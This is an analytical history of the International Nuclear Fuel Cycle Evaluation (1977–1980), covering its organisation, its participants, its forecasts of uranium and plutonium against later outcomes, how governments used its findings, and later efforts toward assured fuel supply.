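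The Technical Coordinating Committee consisted only of the 22 co-chairs. Its official task was to coordinate the working groups on technical matters, but it also wrote the Summary and Overview. The working group reports filled eight volumes, so most ministers would see little beyond the committee's text. To condense the reports, the committee had to decide which qualifications to keep, and countries with a co-chair had a say in those decisions that other participants lacked.

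Abram Chayes, an American law professor who had presided over the Washington conference, chaired the committee. The members elected him "Temporary Chairman" at the first meeting and reconfirmed him at each later meeting, nine in all. The title presumably helped governments that did not want an American formally in charge of a study an American president had proposed, and it let them replace him if he pushed his government's case too hard.

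All the participants met in two plenary conferences, the first in November 1978 and the second in Vienna from 25 to 27 February 1980. The IAEA's board authorised the agency to organise meetings, act as secretariat for the committee and the plenaries, and contribute where it had particular expertise. The agency provided scientific secretaries or rapporteurs for six of the eight groups and reproduced about 25,000 pages of report material. At the first plenary's request, it also agreed to publish the reports.

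The IAEA, however, was only one of five participating organisations, alongside the European Commission, the UN and two energy agencies of the industrial countries, and it did not own the evaluation. The national co-chairs led the drafting, and the participants sent their reports to governments without needing the IAEA board's approval. Governments therefore did not have to reopen the agency's statute or argue over seats on its board. The disadvantage was that the final conference dissolved the groups and the committee and, as in 1958, left no procedure for revising the findings if the evidence changed. The IAEA kept the documents but had no mandate to update them.

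Secrecy limited what the experts could tell each other. In 1978 the US Department of Energy wrote a guide to classifying information about proliferation, partly to protect sensitive material connected with INFCE, and gave it to other governments to encourage them to do the same. The department also kept the more detailed version of its own proliferation assessment secret. Judging how easily a state could use a civilian plant to make nuclear weapons requires some of this information, so experts from countries without such weapons had to take parts of the argument on trust. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had drawn the same complaint in 1946, but in INFCE a delegation could at least question the Americans in the room and put its own calculations into the record.

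### Reports without dissent

The final plenary noted "with satisfaction" that no working group had attached separate or dissenting views to its report. When members of a group disagreed, they had to find wording that everyone could accept. The delegates added that, as with any consensus document, the absence of dissenting views did not mean that every member was "in full agreement with every word".

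The Summary and Overview handles disagreement in two ways. On the reuse of plutonium in ordinary reactors, it says that the economic advantage was unlikely to be large but that some countries nevertheless saw reuse as a contribution to their energy independence, so each side could quote the part that supported its position. On the bomb potential of plutonium from power reactors, it records that the US government had declared such plutonium usable in weapons and that no other nuclear-weapon state had challenged the statement. The experts could accept this as an accurate account of what the US government had said without endorsing the claim.

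Consensus of this kind makes a report easy to misuse. In *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, Hanrahan (1980) told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, that people were claiming American agreement with passages favourable to reprocessing. He drafted a reply for the commissioners that quoted the American ambassador, Smith, who had told the final plenary that he did not mean to imply that any nation agreed with "every statement in the report". The reply was accurate, but the US government had helped to create the problem by accepting reports that did not show who held which view. If the reports had included dissenting opinions, readers could have seen that the Americans and the Japanese disagreed about plutonium, and roughly why.

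Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told Parliament that the participating governments had "adopted" the reports (Hansard, 1980). According to the communiqué of the final plenary, however, the conference "received" the reports and submitted them to governments, recalling that nobody was committed to the results. Those terms made it easier for delegates to accept a compromise, which a minister could then present at home as a decision.

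### How many took part

INFCE admitted more countries as it proceeded, so the number of participants depends on the date. Forty countries attended the Washington conference. Cook, in *How Carter's nuclear policy backfired abroad*, counted 52 while the work was in progress, and in 1979 the US Department of Energy reported more than fifty besides the United States. Skjoldebrand gives a final total of 66, which matches the European Commission's list of participants.

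Other figures are harder to reconcile. Skjoldebrand reports 134 working group meetings between 1977 and 1979, and a mailing list of 700 people for the groups' papers. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (Donnelly, 1980) gives 61 meetings involving 519 experts from 46 countries and five international organisations.

The IAEA and Donnelly were probably counting different things. The IAEA serviced the meetings, so it had reason to count every session, including those of any subgroups and drafting parties. Its total averages about 17 meetings per group, while Donnelly's averages seven or eight, which is plausible for full sessions over two years. The mailing list would include officials who read the papers but never attended. Donnelly's 46 countries may be the ones that sent experts to the working groups, while the other 20 took part only in the plenaries or by correspondence. This is a guess,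 though it fits all the numbers. If it is right, nearly a third of the participating countries had no expert present when the groups wrote their reports, and their equal footing was largely formal.

### Participants outside the treaty

The European Commission's list of participants includes India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, France and Spain, all of which were outside the NPT throughout the evaluation. Spain joined in 1987 and Brazil in 1998, while India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. France, Argentina and South Africa joined in the 1990s, as Fischer records in his history of the IAEA.

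Ten other participants were also outside the treaty. Egypt had signed it in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, and Algeria, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Kuwait, Niger, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had not completed ratification or accession either. Together with the eight above, they made up 18 of the 66 participants, or more than a quarter. Indonesia and Portugal were outside the treaty when the Washington conference met but joined before INFCE ended. China, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty, is absent from the list of participants. By 1998, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, only India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba remained outside the NPT, and all four had taken part in INFCE.

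The participants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty varied a great deal. France had nuclear weapons and sold reprocessing plants. India had tested a nuclear explosive, and Argentina and Brazil wanted to master the whole fuel cycle. South Africa and Niger mined uranium. Kuwait and Qatar had little or no nuclear industry. Some objected to the treaty itself, which France and India considered discriminatory, while others simply had not ratified it yet.

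Five countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty co-chaired working groups. India and Egypt were two of the three co-chairs of the group on fuel supply, and France was one of the three on enrichment. Argentina and Spain were the only co-chairs of the group on spent fuel, so two countries that had not accepted the treaty's safeguards led the study of one of the most sensitive materials in the civilian fuel cycle. Pakistan, Israel, South Africa and Brazil, which were also outside the treaty, chaired none.

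### Whether to invite them

The simplest argument for inviting countries outside the treaty was that the evaluation was largely about them. In the 1970s suppliers worried most about India's nuclear explosion, the plants that Brazil and Pakistan had ordered, and France's willingness to sell. Experts from treaty members could have studied these issues alone, but the governments concerned would have had no reason to accept the results.

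Requiring NPT membership would have been especially impractical for Washington because France, which led in reprocessing and breeders, would almost certainly have stayed away. West Germany and Japan might then have doubted the value of a plutonium study that left out their main competitor and supplier of reprocessing.

Open participation could also reduce some of the problems caused by the suppliers' guidelines drawn up in London. Loosch (1978), in *International nuclear fuel cycle evaluation program (INFCE)*, saw two main drawbacks in the guidelines. They were exclusive, and a buyer who accepted them still had no guarantee of supply. He thought that unbiased work in INFCE could help to remove both, even though it would produce no agreement. His argument was stronger for the first. INFCE dealt with exclusiveness directly by admitting buyers as equals, but because the study bound nobody, it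 could only examine how a guarantee might work. Cook thought that Carter's nuclear policies had backfired, but counted the launch of INFCE as their main positive achievement.

The invitation gave American diplomats something to offer India alongside their demands. On the same visit to New Delhi, Nye warned that, under legislation then before Congress, the United States would have to end nuclear cooperation "as amicably as possible" unless India accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's civilian nuclear facilities, within two years. By the Americans' own account, the Indians asked detailed questions about the idea, which the Americans had expected them to dismiss as politically unacceptable. India never accepted full-scope safeguards. Nye also mildly suggested that India would be welcome in the suppliers' group, but got no response. Membership would have required India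 to enforce controls that it rejected and that INFCE participants only had to discuss.

The objection to an open study was that it rewarded countries for staying out of the NPT. In INFCE, a country that had refused to join the treaty had the same rights as one that had joined and complied. It got the same promise that its fuel choices would be respected, and sometimes served as a chair. Treaty members already had the same grievance about the London guidelines. A government deciding whether to ratify could reasonably have concluded that membership brought few privileges.

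INFCE did not require participants to stop working on nuclear weapons. Pakistan was secretly building a centrifuge plant during these years, and South Africa was enriching uranium for its first bomb. Neither programme depended on anything learned in INFCE, but taking part in a respectable international study made both countries look slightly more like ordinary users of nuclear power.

The weight of the objection depends on what the outsiders received, which was some prestige and information, some of it useful for planning a civilian programme. They did not get fuel, equipment or secret weapons data. The United States offered material rewards through other channels, where it favoured treaty members. Subject to congressional approval, it offered the IAEA up to $1 million a year for five years for technical assistance limited to developing countries in the NPT. It offered another $1 million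 a year to supply low-enriched uranium to research reactors, with preference for the same countries. These sums were small compared with the cost of a power reactor, but they show that a government could open a study to everyone and still reserve the benefits of cooperation for countries that accepted safeguards.

Despite earlier fears, open participation does not appear to have discouraged countries from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Indonesia ratified it in July 1979, while the working groups were still meeting, Turkey in 1980, two months after the final plenary, and Egypt in 1981. Taking part also does not appear to have persuaded the most reluctant countries to join, as some had hoped. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa waited until the 1990s, after changes of government at home and in their regions, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because of rivalries that a study of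 the fuel cycle could not settle.

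## What the fuel cycle evaluation found and how governments used it

INFCE's findings on uranium, plutonium and breeders all depended on a forecast of how many reactors the world would build. The working groups' main forecast covered countries outside the communist bloc. Those countries had roughly 150 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1980, and the groups expected them to have between 834 and 1,207 gigawatts by 2000 (Bennett, *Estimated natural uranium requirements to the year 2000*, IAEA article, 1981). One gigawatt is about the output of one large reactor, so even the low figure meant opening about 34 large reactors a year for 20 years.

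### Uranium, plutonium and spent fuel

The experts compared the fuel these reactors would need with what the mines could supply. Without recycling, reactors would need 120,000 to 136,000 tonnes of uranium a year by 2000 on the low forecast, and 175,000 to 200,000 on the high one. Mines could produce about 39,000 tonnes in 1978. Hanrahan reports that the experts thought production might peak at 110,000 to 120,000 tonnes in the 1990s under the best conditions, and would then fall to about 20,000 by 2025 as known deposits ran out. They did not expect serious trouble before 2000 if companies kept exploring, but most of the new supply would have to come from undiscovered deposits.

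Keeny explains in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that the main argument for breeders was expected uranium scarcity, since they can in principle get up to 100 times as much energy from the same amount of uranium. The INFCE experts thought breeders could have a considerable economic advantage if builders cut costs enough, but warned that any country developing them would have to accept a substantial economic penalty in the early years. They thought a significant number of breeders could be running by 2000, and their forecast included 22 to 38 gigawatts of breeder capacity.

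They expected little economic gain from thermal recycling, which means putting plutonium back into ordinary reactors. It saves some uranium, but reprocessing is expensive, so it pays only if uranium is expensive too. Some governments wanted the option anyway, for reasons listed in *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (Vance and Smith, 1980), a memorandum to Carter from his Secretary of State and his special representative on non-proliferation. These governments doubted that their access to uranium was secure and wanted to avoid a build-up of plutonium in spent fuel, and some had to reprocess for domestic political reasons before they could dispose of waste.

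The experts considered burying spent fuel without reprocessing it a technically realistic option, although it still needed research. Operators had already stored spent fuel in pools of water for up to 20 years. The experts compared the waste from seven fuel cycles and found that the differences in environmental impact were too small to justify choosing one over another. The once-through cycle, in which fuel passes through a reactor once and is then stored, had a slightly greater impact than breeder reactors because it needs more uranium.

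Research reactors caused the least disagreement. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, and the experts agreed that most could switch to less enriched fuel. They added that the change should not impose an economic burden or make the reactors less useful for research.

### Why the experts would not rank the fuel cycles

The United States had hoped that INFCE would identify some fuel cycles as safer than others. The experts identified the sensitive points, such as enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium stores. But they concluded that every cycle carried some proliferation risk, that none was inherently incompatible with non-proliferation, and that ranking the sensitive points by risk would be arbitrary.

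They argued that the risk depends on more than the technology. Suppose two countries run identical reactors on low-enriched uranium, but one buys its fuel abroad and the other has its own enrichment plant. They use the same fuel cycle, yet only the second could go on to make bomb-grade uranium at home. The risk also changes with time. The radioactivity that protects spent fuel fades over the decades, which makes the plutonium easier to reach. The breeder group therefore estimated that diversion from a breeder cycle would be no greater a problem than diversion from ordinary reactors that recycled plutonium or, in the long term, from the once-through cycle. Safeguards might also improve, so a ranking that was right in 1980 could be wrong later.

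This is a good argument against a single permanent ranking, but a government that has to choose a fuel cycle for a particular country over the next few decades can still make some comparisons. The US Department of Energy made one in an assessment that Hanrahan quotes. It rated the once-through cycle with stored spent fuel as more resistant to proliferation than any cycle using highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium, because the once-through cycle never contains material that can go directly into a weapon. Even the INFCE experts leaned this way in places. They thought once-through reactors could be made adequately resistant in the short and medium term under proper safeguards, and said that reprocessing, if it developed, would need the best protective measures available.

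The experts also examined ways to make plutonium cycles safer. Operators could keep plutonium mixed with uranium throughout ("co-processing"), leave or add radioactive material to make it dangerous to handle ("spiking"), or put the reprocessing and fuel plants on one site to avoid transport. The experts judged that these measures would do a lot to prevent theft but little to stop a government, presumably because a government that owns the plant can alter the process. Critics had found the same weakness in denaturing in 1946. The experts put more faith in safeguards and in institutional arrangements such as multinational plants and international storage of plutonium, though they warned that multinational plants could also spread sensitive technology. Farinelli, reviewing the technical outcome, called the results "significant, although not spectacular" and found no really new strategy among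 them.

### Three readings

The *INFCE Status Report* of November 1979, written before the final plenary, says the conventional view among the Americans working on INFCE was that the United States would win some points and lose others. The European Commission reported on the results in 1980, after the plenary. On 12 May 1980, an interagency group completed *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a paper for Carter from the Policy Review Committee (PRC), where his senior officials discussed foreign policy.

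| Subject | *INFCE Status Report*, November 1979 | European Commission, 1980 | PRC, May 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in ordinary reactors | Gain: marginal economics acknowledged | An option worth keeping open | Marginal at best, but several allies want to keep the option |
| Breeders | Loss: strong economic case made for them | Could play a major part in the long term | Allies remain committed to them for energy security |
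| Uranium | Loss: future supply seriously underestimated | Supply very uncertain, so importers should use it efficiently | Enough for current reactors into the early 21st century |
| Proliferation risk | Loss: close to treating all cycles as equal | No cycle free of risk, none ruled out | Many countries now recognise the risks of plutonium |
| Waste | Gain: reprocessing brings no advantage | Differences between cycles not decisive | Reprocessing unnecessary, though Britain, France and Japan still prefer it |

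The Commission concluded that INFCE had "by and large" confirmed the European Community's policy of keeping open the option of recycling plutonium, which required reprocessing, in both ordinary reactors and breeders. But INFCE can hardly have been the reason for the policy, because the Commission had sent its proposals to the Council in 1977 and ministers approved them on 18 February 1980, a week before the final plenary. INFCE provided agreed statements that did not contradict the policy. The Commission also concluded from the results that the American attempt to promote radically new fuel cycles was "not at all likely" to succeed.

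The PRC paper found INFCE's analysis and recent nuclear trends "both encouraging and disappointing". The encouraging news was largely economic. Demand for nuclear power was slipping, estimates of uranium resources were rising, and breeders were getting more expensive, all of which weakened the case for plutonium. But Europe and Japan still planned large-scale reprocessing, and the United States had made no real progress with India, Pakistan or South Africa. An annex to the paper added that INFCE had produced no technical fix that would eliminate plutonium.

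The American readings differ most on uranium. In November 1979 officials counted INFCE's treatment of supply as a loss because it made breeders look necessary. Six months later the PRC drafters listed adequate uranium among the encouraging points. They combined INFCE's analysis with newer market trends and considered only the current generation of reactors, which made the supply outlook seem better. The experts had said both that supply could meet demand for some time and that this would require large discoveries, so a reader could emphasise either point.

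### Governments' numbers

The final communiqué, which Skjoldebrand reproduces, describes INFCE as a "nonpolitical technical and analytic study". The experts kept their promise to make no policy recommendations. But the capacity forecasts combined national estimates by IAEA members with studies by two energy agencies of the industrial countries. A ministry that wanted money for reactors had a strong incentive to submit its full building programme. INFCE's mandate included a promise to respect each country's choices, which must have made it awkward for other delegations to lower the figures.

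July 1979 forecasts by the US Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, give some idea of the effect. Both sets of figures, from Bennett and Hanrahan, are in gigawatts and exclude the communist countries.

| Year | INFCE | US Energy Information Administration |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 243–272 | 216–247 |
| 1990 | 374–460 | 305–376 |
| 1995 | 550–771 | 418–552 |
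| 2000 | 834–1,207 | 550–750 |

The forecasts for 1985 are fairly close, since most of the reactors they count were already under construction. The forecasts for later years diverge because they depend more on plans, and for 2000 the highest American figure is below INFCE's lowest. Vance and Smith called the INFCE projections "outdated and much too high" and wanted to say so at the final plenary.

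High demand forecasts helped the case for breeders, but the reasoning was circular. Governments planned large nuclear programmes, the experts added up the plans and found that uranium would run short, and governments could then cite the shortage to justify breeders. The experts' supply estimate also made a shortage look more likely. They included reactors that nobody had ordered in their demand forecasts, but their figure for uranium production in 2025 allowed only for known deposits. They mentioned "speculative" uranium resources, but thought miners might not bring these into production until after 2025.

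The absence of dissenting views in the published volumes also hid how isolated the Americans were. Vance and Smith told Carter that where views differed, the American position was more often than not "shared by only a small minority". They also reported that Japan had formulated the conclusion that suppliers should be predictable in using their right to approve reprocessing. Japan was seeking such approvals from the United States at the time, so the conclusion, though reasonable, was also its negotiating position.

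Some officials were franker in private than their governments were in public. In 1977 Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese nuclear executive and adviser to the Foreign Ministry, told American officials that plutonium was "not an economic fuel" at present and that commercial use was neither possible nor necessary in the near term. He still wanted Japan to continue the research. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) includes a record of the conversation. For Japan the issue was security of supply, which a cost comparison could not settle.

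Politics did not determine every finding, however. Japan and Britain, both committed to reprocessing, chaired the group that found little economic advantage in thermal recycling. If governments had been able to write whatever they liked, they would probably have left that finding out. Politics had more influence on the forecasts, because nobody could yet prove a government wrong.

### The forecasts and what happened

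The forecasts began to look too high almost at once. Bennett reported in 1981 that several countries had already cut their programmes, and that INFCE's low figure was now about the middle of the IAEA's range. He also recalled that the experts had emphasised the uncertainty and warned that actual capacity might fall outside their range.

In 2000, the entire world, including the countries INFCE had left out, had about 350 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, well under half of INFCE's low forecast for the countries it covered. By mid-2015 the world total was still only 379 gigawatts, according to NS Energy's *Nuclear fuel report background information*. INFCE's low forecast had the non-communist countries alone reaching nearly that much, 374 gigawatts, by 1990.

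The forecast error was largest for developing countries. A 1980 table in the IAEA Bulletin, based on data gathered for INFCE, projected that they would have 105 to 190 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. The developing countries of Asia, including South Korea and Taiwan, were operating 23 gigawatts that year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing*. This was most of the developing countries' nuclear capacity.

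Because the reactors were not built, the uranium shortage did not arrive. Mining Technology reports that reactors worldwide needed an estimated 68,920 tonnes in 2025, a little over half of INFCE's lowest once-through figure for 2000. Mines produced around 60,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Appendix 1*, three times what the experts had expected from the deposits they knew of. After more than four decades of further mining, identified resources stood at 7.93 million tonnes at the start of 2023, according to Creamer Media's *Sufficient uranium resources exist, investments needed to sustain high nuclear energy growth* (2025). That is over twice the 2.9 to 3.4 million tonnes that INFCE's low forecast implied all the reactors built by 2000 would need over their whole lives.

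Uranium prices followed the same course. The spot price had risen from $8 to $40 a pound after the 1973 oil embargo. By 1997 it was about $12, which Keeny calculated was less than a tenth of the mid-1970s price after inflation. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, Nye (1987) explained that high prices lead people to mine more, and the extra supply brings prices down again. He and Keeny had both worked on a Ford Foundation study that predicted this in early 1977 and influenced Carter's policy. Both had a stake in the prediction, but the later prices support it.

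Breeders did worse than ordinary reactors. France shut down Superphénix in 1998 after many technical, legal and safety problems. The energy consultant Mycle Schneider, quoted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, called it the only commercial-size plutonium breeder ever built. Japan's Monju breeder ran for only 250 days in more than 20 years. Once uranium was cheap, few buyers had a reason to accept the early penalty the INFCE experts had described.

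American scepticism was closer to the truth, but the American forecast was also too high. The Energy Information Administration's lowest figure for 2000 was 550 gigawatts, about 200 more than the world built. National programmes inflated the INFCE numbers, but analysts with less stake in those programmes also failed to foresee how much costs, opposition and slow growth in electricity demand would limit nuclear power. Keeny's group did not expect American utilities to go the next 20 years without ordering a new reactor.

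The PRC drafters were more careful about plutonium surpluses. They calculated that if every European and Japanese plant ran as planned, by 2000 the two regions would have over 350 tonnes more plutonium than their breeders and other advanced reactors needed. If the plants were late and ran at less than a third of capacity, as earlier ones had, there would be little or no surplus. An intermediate case gave about 100 tonnes in Europe and 60 in Japan. Because the drafters gave the conditions behind each figure, a reader could see that the surplus depended most on how well the plants would work. The National Security Archive reported in 2017 that Japan owned 48 tonnes of separated plutonium with no clearly defined use for it.

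### What governments did with the results

Nye considered INFCE a success. According to his 1987 account, the Carter administration wanted to take the subject of plutonium away from atomic energy ministries, which listened to their industries and "thought everything was fine", and to involve foreign ministries and presidents' offices. It had not expected other countries to repeat its views. Nye also said that INFCE had eased some of the anger over Carter's early announcements.

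His second point has good support. Vance and Smith also thought that INFCE had eased tensions, at least while it lasted, and the Commission credited it with making the debate less emotional. In his first point, he judges INFCE by a lower standard than the administration had set at the time. Carter's 1977 directive called for the "development and promotion of alternative, non-sensitive, nuclear fuel cycles", and Nye had told UN delegations much the same. INFCE failed by that standard. Keeny, who sympathised with Carter's policy, thought the United States had moved too quickly and ended up "largely isolated".

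INFCE gave governments a reason to postpone decisions, most of them American. The United States put off setting the terms on which its allies could reprocess American-supplied fuel, and in the meantime handled requests one at a time. It extended a temporary arrangement for Japan's Tokai Mura plant. American regulators suspended their proceedings on plutonium fuel until INFCE ended. Vance and Smith noted that under the interim policy the United States had not refused any request to send fuel for reprocessing. Meanwhile, France and Britain pressed ahead with large new reprocessing plants, and Japan passed a law allowing a commercial one. The delay probably helped relations between allies more than it slowed the spread of plutonium.

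When INFCE ended, supporters of reprocessing tried to use it to argue their case. In the British Parliament, a member named Skeet asked whether the results had vindicated the country's stand on reprocessing. The minister said only that the government would consider the findings, according to Hansard. In the United States, a pro-nuclear group that included seven Nobel laureates cited INFCE in a letter asking Carter to let the suspended proceedings resume. A bill to require them to resume failed in committee by one vote.

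The more important use was inside the administration. Gerard Smith, the special representative, wanted multi-year agreements letting Japan and Western Europe reprocess American-supplied fuel for their breeder programmes. He argued that these programmes would continue whatever Washington did and that INFCE had affirmed their importance. The PRC paper gave Carter a choice between a version of this proposal and continued case-by-case approval. Smith's opponents thought he was treating a forecast as a fact. Robert Gallucci, on the State Department's policy planning staff, denied that breeders were inevitable and pointed out that each fuel load would contain enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons. Gerald Oplinger, of the National Security Council staff, warned that the planned reprocessing plants would far exceed the needs of all the world's breeder programmes.

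Gallucci was right about the future of breeders, but the United States had limited means of acting on his view. It had no right to veto reprocessing within the European Community, and the PRC drafters estimated that more than 70 per cent of European and Japanese spent fuel would be free of American control by 2000 unless Washington negotiated new rights. It could have blocked reprocessing by Japan, but that would have considerably harmed an ally while the French and British plants kept operating. Smith opened talks with the allies in the summer of 1980 with Carter's approval, but Carter lost the election that November. The Reagan administration gave Japan long-term advance consent in an agreement reached in 1987. INFCE made this accommodation easier to defend, but Washington had so little leverage that it would probably have reached it anyway.

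Cases in which the evaluation itself changed a government's mind are harder to find. The PRC drafters could point to broad agreement by 1980 on several American aims, including a halt to new exports of reprocessing technology by the main suppliers and lower enrichment for research reactors. INFCE probably helped on research reactors, since it produced a specific finding that required few governments to give up much. The export restraint had begun earlier, in the London suppliers' talks. Nye's best example of a change of mind came from outside INFCE. In July 1977 he showed a French official intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb, and the official replied that if it was true, France would have to change its position on selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. An open study that included Pakistan could not have used such secret evidence about one buyer.

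Developing countries had reason to see INFCE differently. American officials counted among their gains that it had played down those countries' need for reprocessing and breeders. The technical reason was that breeders suited only countries with large electricity grids, since a small grid may fail when one big reactor shuts down. One version of the PRC proposal for long-term approval to use plutonium then required a large grid and an advanced nuclear programme, along with non-proliferation commitments. Only Western Europe and Japan, which were American allies, met these requirements. The engineering point about grids was sound, but the size of a country's grid does not show whether the country can be trusted. The drafters thought this version less open to charges of discrimination than the alternatives, but they warned that developing countries might still claim an equal right to develop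 the technology for their future energy needs.

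## Assured supply and proliferation resistance after 1980

A government that can count on buying reactor fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. Suppliers who worry about proliferation therefore have an interest in being reliable. But they also want conditions on what they sell, and each new condition is another possible reason to stop deliveries. A buyer facing more and more conditions may decide that having its own plant is safer. Governments that attach conditions to exports of AI chips face much the same problem.

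*Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979), written for the US Department of Energy while INFCE was still meeting, grouped buyers' worries about supply by when the problems might arise. Within a few years, a supplier might fail to deliver fuel it had already sold, as Canada did in 1977 when it held back uranium under contract to Japan and other customers. Over the next ten or twenty years, a buyer might find no supplier willing to sign a contract on acceptable terms and then keep to it. Towards the end of the century, uranium might run short.

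If a mine stopped delivering uranium, the output of the reactor it supplied would not fall for nearly two years, because milling, conversion, enrichment and fabrication take more than 20 months for a reload. Utilities and governments also held large stocks. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most major nuclear countries could lose all their uranium deliveries and keep generating for three to six years. A loss of enrichment would be more serious, though it too might take several years to affect output. A loss of fabrication would be worse still, because fuel assemblies made for one reactor generally do not fit another.

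Contracts for later decades were the harder problem. An enrichment plant takes years to build and runs for decades, so a government deciding whether to build one has to guess who will sell to it in fifteen years, and on what terms. A few exporters were also so large that any one of them could disrupt the market by leaving it. Australia stayed out from 1972 to 1976, and Canada in effect withdrew in 1977. A fuel reserve does little about this because it runs out. Yet most of the schemes governments later discussed included a reserve, and it is the only kind of scheme the IAEA has built.

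### What a cut-off costs

Suppose a country can buy enriched uranium abroad or make its own for an extra $200 million a year. Suppose also that a cut-off by its suppliers would cost it $2 billion, and that owning a plant would remove this risk completely. If the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year, buying carries an expected loss of $100 million a year, which is less than the extra cost of the plant. At 10 per cent the two are equal, and above that the plant is cheaper.

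Now add a fuel bank that would cover three quarters of the loss. A cut-off then costs the country only $500 million, and buying stays cheaper until the yearly chance reaches 40 per cent. The general rule is:

threshold = extra yearly cost of the plant ÷ loss that the bank does not cover

| Buyer's position (invented figures) | Loss it expects from a cut-off | Buying is cheaper while the yearly chance is below |
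|---|---|---|
| No fuel bank | $2,000 million | 10% |
| Bank covers three quarters of the loss | $500 million | 40% |
| Same bank, but the buyer sees only an even chance that it will deliver | $1,250 million | 16% |
| Bank exists, but its conditions exclude the buyer | $2,000 million | 10% |

A buyer's trust in the bank matters nearly as much as the size of the stock. If the buyer thinks the bank is as likely to refuse as to deliver, the bank loses most of its benefit. It provides no benefit to a state that its conditions exclude.

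Suppliers' conditions affect the chance that supply will be cut off. A buyer that estimates this chance at 6 per cent will buy fuel rather than build a plant. If the supplier's parliament then adds new grounds for stopping exports, the buyer might raise its estimate to 12 per cent and start planning a plant, unless it also has access to the fuel bank.

The example leaves out any value a government places on being able to build a bomb. A government that privately values an enrichment plant's bomb potential at $150 million a year faces a net extra cost of only $50 million. Its threshold is 2.5 per cent without the bank and 10 per cent with it. Fuel guarantees therefore work best on governments that only want electricity, which are not the ones that worry other states most. Even a perfect guarantee may come too late if a country has already paid for a plant, because it then compares the price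 of foreign fuel with just the cost of running the plant.

### Working Group 3 and the committee that followed

INFCE's Working Group 3 examined supply. Australia, a uranium exporter, chaired the group with two buyers, the Philippines and Switzerland. The IAEA published the group's 104-page report in 1980 as *Assurances of long-term supply of technology, fuel and heavy water and services*. The full title ends "in the interest of national needs consistent with non-proliferation".

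The group mainly wanted suppliers to be more predictable. It wanted governments to move gradually towards common export conditions, so that buyers would not face different demands from every seller, and to negotiate changes to existing contracts instead of imposing them. The European Commission summarised the aim as a more stable and uniform supply system that remained compatible with non-proliferation. For emergencies, the group considered a network through which utilities and governments could lend each other fuel, and an international fuel bank with its own stock.

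Neff and Jacoby expected uniform conditions from sellers to make supply more secure over the next decade or two, and thought that continued disagreement would endanger both supply and non-proliferation. They were probably right about Japan and West Germany, which could meet such conditions. But uniform conditions leave a buyer who cannot meet them worse off than before, because there is no more lenient seller to turn to, so India and Brazil had good reason to prefer a market in which the sellers disagreed.

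Skjoldebrand records that delegates at INFCE's final plenary said the evaluation had found ways to strengthen supply assurance while minimising the risk of proliferation. Their mandate did not allow them to adopt any. The European Commission doubted that agreement would come easily. It noted that INFCE had not calmed fears that "certain governments", probably chiefly the United States, would keep disrupting nuclear trade by acting alone.

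Four months later, in June 1980, the IAEA's board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply to continue the work. The committee was to advise on how states could obtain nuclear material, equipment, technology and services on a more predictable, long-term basis, "in accordance with mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) contains the committee's account of its first two years. About 50 IAEA member states attended the committee's sessions and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus.

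Progress was slow. The delegates spent much of the first two sessions deciding how to choose officers, rotate the chair and distribute documents. At the third, they listed eight headings for possible discussion, on the understanding that listing a topic committed nobody to anything. They then began work on two, principles of nuclear cooperation and emergency mechanisms, and planned a preliminary discussion of a third, ways to revise existing agreements. This agenda was more or less Working Group 3's programme.

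Committee members sent in proposals for the principles, and the secretariat kept a catalogue of them that remained open to additions. A working group condensed the catalogue, and the committee's officers then produced a simpler version. In April 1982 the delegates reviewed this text principle by principle and, for several principles, found wording that most of them could accept, "subject to agreement on the document as a whole". They reported good prospects for a consensus document. The officers suggested sending the board a report on the results in time for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, then planned for 1983.

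The committee stopped meeting in 1987 with the principles still unsettled and never produced the document. The UN conference, which did not open until that year, also failed to agree on any principles. The most likely explanation for the committee's failure is its mandate. The board had asked for "mutually acceptable" conditions without defining the phrase, and buyers and suppliers had already failed to find such conditions in the 1970s. Leading suppliers wanted safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities and a say over reprocessing. Many buyers wanted a promise that suppliers would add no new conditions to existing contracts. Delegates could compromise on wording but had no authority to give up either side's demands. Because they had accepted each principle only as part of a complete text, disagreement over a few principles held up the rest.

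Cheap uranium probably mattered as well. By the mid-1980s a buyer could sign commercial contracts with several competing sellers, which gave it much of the assurance the committee was trying to negotiate. Governments therefore had less reason to make concessions for a guarantee they did not expect to need.

### International plutonium storage

INFCE's experts had also favoured putting surplus plutonium into international stores. The IAEA's statute had allowed something like this since 1956, but the agency had never used the power. An expert group open to all IAEA members tried to work out how the agency might use it. According to Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, the group's members assumed that a country would deposit any separated plutonium it did not currently need for reactors, fuel production or research, and withdraw it when it needed it.

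They could not agree on how much plutonium counted as "excess", where the stores should be, or when an owner could have its plutonium back. All three questions were difficult for countries with breeder programmes. A utility waiting for a delayed breeder could say it needed its whole stock, even if the reactor was ten years away.

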